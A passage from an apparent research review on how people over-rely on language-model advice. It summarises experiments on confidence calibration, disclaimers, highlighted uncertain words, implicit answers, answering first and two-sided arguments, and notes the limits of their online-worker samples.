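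As long as w is positive, an answer that sounded more certain than another before this correction should still sound more certain afterwards. The correction can therefore improve calibration but not discrimination. The method can also start from a signal other than the original wording, such as the probabilities the model gave to its words or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. That could improve discrimination if the signal is better than the wording at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

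Yeh and colleagues report that their method improved calibration by up to 58% on question sets like those used to fit it. The team used language models instead of human readers to work out how much confidence each phrase conveys. The gains concern how confident the answers sound, so they don't establish whether people would accept the right ones.

### Disclaimers, highlights and extra effort

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people think before they follow a model. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, who answered two logic questions from American law school admissions tests and estimated how many beans were in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. One group got ordinary advice. The others got one of three modified versions:

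- The disclaimer version ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- The highlighted version marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The d′ and c values are calculated from the two rates.

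| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

With highlights and implicit answers, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also seem to have followed less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer improved both rates. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of right advice people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. Only the disclaimer reliably raised this ratio, and only on the logic questions.

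This success is surprising because the disclaimer was the same under every piece of advice. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, but the evidence is weak. The team compared this ratio twelve times, so one result this strong would not be unusual even if none of the changes worked. The result also comes from only two questions. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer, which such a short experiment could not detect.

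The bean estimates show more clearly how extra effort can reduce reliance without improving judgement. The implicit version left out the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves to get the model's estimate. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, people followed good advice 91% of the time when it included the estimate and 67% when it didn't. They resisted bad advice 15% of the time with the estimate and 43% without it. They told good advice from bad about equally well in both cases (d′ of about 0.3). Many people apparently didn't think the advice was worth the calculation.

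The highlights had a different problem, because a low probability is ambiguous. It means that the model could easily have chosen another word, either because it was unsure of a fact or because several words would have fitted equally well. The team did not tell participants how it chose the highlighted words. People who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who got ordinary advice did.

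People's confidence in this experiment was a poor guide to whether they had made the right decision about following the advice. On the logic questions, it rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

Everyone in Bo and colleagues' study answered before seeing the advice, which is one way to make people think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, using a simulated AI that suggested changes to meals rather than a language model. Some people had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

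If a company tested such a design by asking users whether they liked it, it would probably drop the design. Answering first is also not enough to prevent overreliance. People in Bo and colleagues' control group had already given their own answers to the logic questions, but they still followed wrong advice 56% of the time. The physics reader has no answer of her own, so she would mostly be guessing at this step.

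### Arguments for and against

Another remedy is to give people an opposing argument, so they don't have to think of objections themselves. In the fact-checking study by Si, Goyal and colleagues, people with a model's explanation worked faster than those with retrieved text and were about as accurate, but they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people arguments on both sides of a claim reduced this overreliance, but they still did not do significantly better than those who had only the retrieved text. As Kim and colleagues point out, the study was small, with 16 participants per condition.

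The exam study by Palod and colleagues had similar results. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw a one-sided explanation, but they also accepted fewer right ones, and the differences could be due to chance. The verification account may explain why the benefit is limited, because adding an opposing argument that people can't check leaves them with two arguments they can't check instead of one.

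### Who took part in these studies

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from online workers answering questions that don't affect their lives. Kim and colleagues' two experiments, Bo and colleagues' comparison, the trivia game, and the studies by Buçinca and colleagues and Si and colleagues all used such workers. These studies provide no evidence about how sources, hedges, highlighted words or implicit answers affect professionals at work. Disclaimers have slightly broader support, since Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on a model's wrong guidance. The research on interactive displays for arithmetic also involved students.

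Warren and colleagues reached a broader group through a survey panel matched to American adults on age, education and other characteristics. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, about 96% said they verified a chatbot's answers at least some of the time. What people report is hard to compare with what they do, but in the Theta experiment about six in ten people never opened a link. Some people may check more carefully when the question is their own, and others may overstate how often they check.

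Sources, hedges and warnings could help professionals either more or less than they help online workers. A pharmacist who gets a dose from a model can compare it with a reference she already knows how to use, so checking takes her less effort than it would take an online worker, and an error matters more. A source or a hedge might therefore help her more. But she may also see hundreds of answers a week, most of them right, and have little time for each. She might stop and think about a warning in a ten-minute experiment but eventually dismiss it without reading it at work. To find out, researchers would have to follow professionals for weeks, record which answers they accepted, and have someone else establish which of those answers were right.
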